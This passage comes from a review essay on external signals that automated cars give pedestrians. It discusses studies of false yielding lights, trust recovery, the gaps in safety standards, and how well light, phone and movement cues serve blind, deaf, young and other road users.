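A message can also reach somebody it isn't meant for. The car from earlier sections starts braking from 50 km/h, 60 metres before a crossing where a woman is waiting. A man standing at the kerb 30 metres before the crossing sees the same yielding light come on. The car reaches him 2.5 seconds later, still travelling at 35 km/h, and he needs 2.9 seconds to cross the lane. If he thinks the light is meant for him and starts to cross as it comes on, he will be in the road when the car arrives, even though nothing has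 failed.

Projecting a car's path onto the road would show a pedestrian that the car is going past. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) tested such projections with several automated vehicles at once. In a comparison with 19 participants, trust was higher when the vehicles projected their paths. But trust dropped whenever a vehicle changed what it was doing, and nine participants found the changed projection hard to read quickly. Without projections, some participants misread the vehicles' movement too, mistaking a vehicle that was slowing to yield for one that had broken down.

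Drivers and cyclists also see the car's signals. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, tested whether one design can serve pedestrians, drivers and cyclists. Forty people each took all three roles in virtual reality, using a steering wheel as drivers and a stationary bicycle as cyclists. A cyan light band around the automated vehicle pulsed when the vehicle was yielding. The scenes were quiet, had bystanders, or had somebody crossing the participant's path.

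| Measure, averaged over the three roles | Without the light | With the light |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safety, from −3 to +3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 20 | 10.2 | 7.8 |

The light improved these ratings in much the same way for each role, so Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can work for everybody. Its effect on behaviour varied more. With the light, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner and cyclists entered 1.4 seconds later, while there was no detectable difference in when pedestrians stepped out. The cyclists' delay may be partly due to the simulator's slow brake response or to the extra time they spent looking at the vehicle.

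Two features of the experiment favour the light. The team wanted to see whether people would understand it without help, but the instructions told them that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. The automated vehicle also yielded every time. In the pedestrian scene, human-driven cars in the far lane kept going, but the analysis covered people's timing and gaze, not how close they came to those cars. The experiment is good evidence that drivers and cyclists won't find the signal a nuisance, but weak evidence about safety.

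### When the signal is wrong

A false yielding signal is the most dangerous kind, because it encourages people to step in front of a moving car. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, studied this at the University of Leeds in a room with a virtual street displayed on its walls. Sixty people each crossed a single lane 50 times. They were told that a bright white band around the car pulsed when the car was yielding. The band came on one second before braking began for half the participants and one second after for the other half. In runs 37 and 50, the band came on but the car drove through at 30 mph (48 km/h).

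The team excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked out in front of cars that weren't yielding. Of the other 53, 19 (36 percent) were on the road when the car passed in the first false run. Only four of them had been on the road when the car passed in any of the 12 earlier runs in which it drove through with no light. The light came on when the car was 38 metres, or 2.8 seconds, away, but crossing the 4.2-metre lane takes 3.5 seconds at an ordinary walk.

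This qualifies the finding, by Dey and colleagues among others, that people go by a car's movement when it contradicts a light. Most people in Leeds did so too, but an average doesn't show the minority who didn't, and they are the ones at risk of being hurt.

In ordinary runs, people stepped out sooner with the early light than with the late one, but they were no more likely to be caught by the first false signal (10 of 28, against 9 of 25). At the second false signal, none of the early-light group were on the road, compared with 5 of the late-light group. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suspect that the early light leaves time to check that the car is really slowing, and that one bad experience taught people to use that time. This explanation is a guess after the fact, but the results weaken the objection that early signals leave people more exposed to false ones.

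A real car would have a second defence, because its software could brake when someone stepped out. A car braking firmly from 30 mph, at 6 metres per second squared, needs 15 metres to stop. If the person stepped out just as the light came on, the software would have about 1.7 seconds to react, which is plenty if its sensors are working. A faulty lamp on an otherwise working car would therefore mostly cause frights and hard braking. The worst case is a single fault that affects both the lamp and the decision to brake.

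Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) had found a more reassuring result in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*. Eighteen people, in two groups of nine, crossed a virtual road 12 times in front of a car that displayed a green figure if it would stop and a yellow hand if it wouldn't. For one group, the display was wrong in the ninth run. All nine waited, including those who saw the green figure while the car kept going.

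The two results are compatible. Only four or five of the nine people saw a false invitation to cross. If each had a 36 percent chance of stepping out, as in Leeds, there would be an 11 to 17 percent chance that none of them did. The people in Leeds had also had 36 runs to get used to the system before it failed, compared with eight in the other study.

People who saw the yellow hand on a car that then stopped also waited, so a false warning wastes time but is safe. Nine of the 18 participants had seen the error, but only two said afterwards that the car had not behaved as expected.

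In an online experiment, the vehicle's movement also did not fully protect people from a misleading signal. Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, showed 149 people a smaller and a larger automated vehicle in a shared space. When the vehicle did not yield but its light band falsely signalled that it would, people felt safer than with a steady light or none. They were watching a screen, so this doesn't show that they would have stepped out.

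### Older people, and whether trust comes back

In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) compared 19 people aged 18 to 40 with 17 aged 65 or over. Participants watched videos of a car approaching through a car park at 15 km/h and imagined crossing an empty parking space. A steady light in the windscreen meant that the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant that it would let them cross. The light matched the car's movement in the first 18 videos but contradicted it in six of the next 18.

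On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust began at 4.75, rose to 5.32 after the correct videos and fell to 4.04 after the faulty ones. Older people trusted the light more throughout, averaging 5.2 against 4.3 for younger people. Their ratings of its usefulness also fell less after the faults, which Hensch and colleagues interpret as a tendency to over-rely on it. The fall in trust did not differ detectably between the age groups.

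Another possible explanation is that older people remembered the faults less well, since participants rated the light only once after each block of 18 videos. The team did not test anyone's memory or eyesight. Half of the faults were harmless because the car drove straight past the parking space while the light invited people to cross it. The other half were dangerous because the car turned into the space with no yielding signal. Neither type is the false invitation that misled people in Leeds, so the experiment does not show how many older people would have stepped out in front of that car.

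Trust recovers quickly after a single fault, though not always completely. In Holländer and colleagues' study, it dropped sharply in the ninth run and was back in the tenth. In Leeds, it fell to about 2 out of 10 and recovered in the next run with a working light, but not completely. Over the following 12 runs, people who had the early light trusted the car less than before the fault and stepped out later. For those with the late light, the remaining loss of trust was too small to distinguish from chance. Hensch and colleagues stopped measuring after the faulty videos, so their study doesn't show whether trust returns after several faults.

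Quick recovery of trust is good for a manufacturer but not clearly good for pedestrians. Someone whose trust returns after one correct signal will soon be as exposed to the next fault as before. Pedestrians in a city with many robotaxis would also see far more correct signals than anyone in these experiments. If a fleet yielded to pedestrians a million times a day and its light came on falsely once for every 100,000 times it yielded, it would give ten false signals a day. If one pedestrian saw each false signal and a third of them stepped out, three or four people a day would depend on the car's emergency braking.

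Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching people what such lights can and can't do, but the linked-display study suggests this may do little. Tran, Parker and colleagues sent half of their participants an explanation of the linked system three days ahead, and that half had 13 collisions, compared with 16 in the other. Tying the lamp to the brakes would do more, but pedestrians would lose the head start. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) looks at a third approach, in which the vehicle shows pedestrians how confident it is, though this would give them one more thing to read.

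### Hazards that need no fault

Every lamp and brake worked in both the two-lane case and the case of the man standing short of the crossing. Car makers have a standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, which covers vehicles that are unsafe although nothing in them has broken. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic malfunctions.

Okada and Gallina, in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of External Human Interfaces*, argue that ISO 21448 leaves out pedestrians in two places. Its guidance on specifying a system starts from the vehicle and its equipment, and does not cover how several road users will share the same piece of road. Its guidance on identifying misuse covers only people who use the system, which excludes a pedestrian who takes the car's light as permission to cross.

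Okada and Gallina describe a video of ordinary drivers. A driver in a queue of traffic flashes the headlights at a crossing. A second driver, coming the other way, can't see past the queue but notices the flash and slows down. A pedestrian with a stroller then walks out from between the queued cars, and the second driver stops in time. Okada and Gallina think the pedestrian took the flash to mean "you can cross now" and so didn't check the other half of the road. The second driver took the same flash as a reason to be careful, and only that caution prevented a collision.

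They propose that engineers analyse a whole junction, with the automated vehicle as one road user among several, and look at where and when people's paths meet and what each signal means to everyone who can see it. For the two-lane street, an engineer would then have to consider what "I am stopping" suggests about the far lane. An engineer who analysed each car separately could find nothing wrong with either.

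The proposal is a position paper with little evidence behind it. Okada and Gallina sorted six incidents involving automated vehicles and judged that two needed the wider view. In one, a robotaxi was stuck at a junction, and in the other, a robotaxi passed very close to people who were still crossing. They haven't tested whether engineers who use the method find more hazards than those who don't.

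### Who is left out

The signals ought to work well for the kind of people who took part in these experiments. Colley and colleagues required a driving licence and normal or corrected eyesight, and their participants were all between 21 and 30. The linked-display study excluded people who were colour-blind or whose mobility impairments might have hindered them in the headset. The Leeds participants were 18 to 35. The table compares how the three approaches would serve other people.

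| Person | Phone or watch | Signal on the vehicle | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Can speak or vibrate | Useless unless it makes a sound | Only what they can hear, which is little from a slow electric car |
| Deaf | Vibration or screen only | Lights and text work | Works |
| Young child | Usually has no phone | Can't read text, and has to learn a light code | No code, but the child has to judge speed |
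| Wheelchair user | Could tell the car that they need longer | Works, but projections on the road look flatter from a seat | Works, but doesn't show how long the car will wait |
| Person looking at a phone | Reaches them on the device in their hand | Missed unless it makes a sound | Missed |
| Visitor from another country | Can use their language | A colour or icon may mean something else | Local habits of yielding may differ |

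Blind people gain least from the lights used in most current designs. Colley and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people preferred clear speech to other kinds of signal. Tran, Parker and colleagues describe an earlier design that links several cars and has one speak for the rest, so that they don't all speak at once. Some participants were reluctant to trust it because they thought of each car as separate. Relying on one car to speak also makes its mistakes more serious.

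The best argument for phones is that they can alert their owners by speech, by vibration or in a language such as Arabic, which a car can't do for everyone in the street at once. A phone could also send its owner's walking speed to the car. A person who moves at 0.8 metres a second needs 4.4 seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane, compared with 2.9 seconds at 1.2 metres a second, so the car could wait longer. Inaccurate positions and unequipped cars are problems for these users too. Deaf people face a further problem, because sound was the alert that participants in the Honda tests noticed reliably.

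Makers of vehicle signals can reply that their lights reach people who have no connected device. The light band in *eHMI for All* uses no words, partly so that children and people who don't speak the local language can follow it. But some of Colley and colleagues' participants wanted amber or red instead of cyan, and those colours already have meanings in traffic.

Colour alone is a poor choice because about one man in twelve of northern European descent has trouble telling red from green. These men can read a traffic light by position, since red is always at the top. The linked crosswalk changed only its colour, so a colour-blind pedestrian might have seen an ordinary crosswalk whether the far lane was dangerous or clear.

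Movement is weakest as a signal for people who don't see the car, such as blind people and those looking at a phone. Its supporters' best reply is that these people shouldn't have to do anything. If the car detects a child or somebody staring at a screen, it can slow down early and wait until they are clear, whether or not they have noticed it. The other two approaches also need this behavior as a backup.

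Culture still affects how pedestrians interpret a car's movement. Colley and colleagues note that customs about who yields vary a good deal between countries, and that their German participants may have interpreted the car's braking according to German habits. In a city where drivers seldom stop for pedestrians, a car that slows down may look as if it is turning or parking. A visitor from that city might wait in front of a stopped car in Munich, and a visitor from Munich might step into the road too readily in that city.

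The approaches would be easier to compare if researchers judged them all by the same measure. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) proposes a questionnaire for this and applies it to cars including one with no display, whose braking and stopping it treats as a signal. It also raises the argument that the second or so an interface saves at a crossing may not justify its cost. That may be right for a sighted adult facing one car, but a blind person who can't tell whether a silent car is waiting could gain much more than a second from an interface, though not from a light band.
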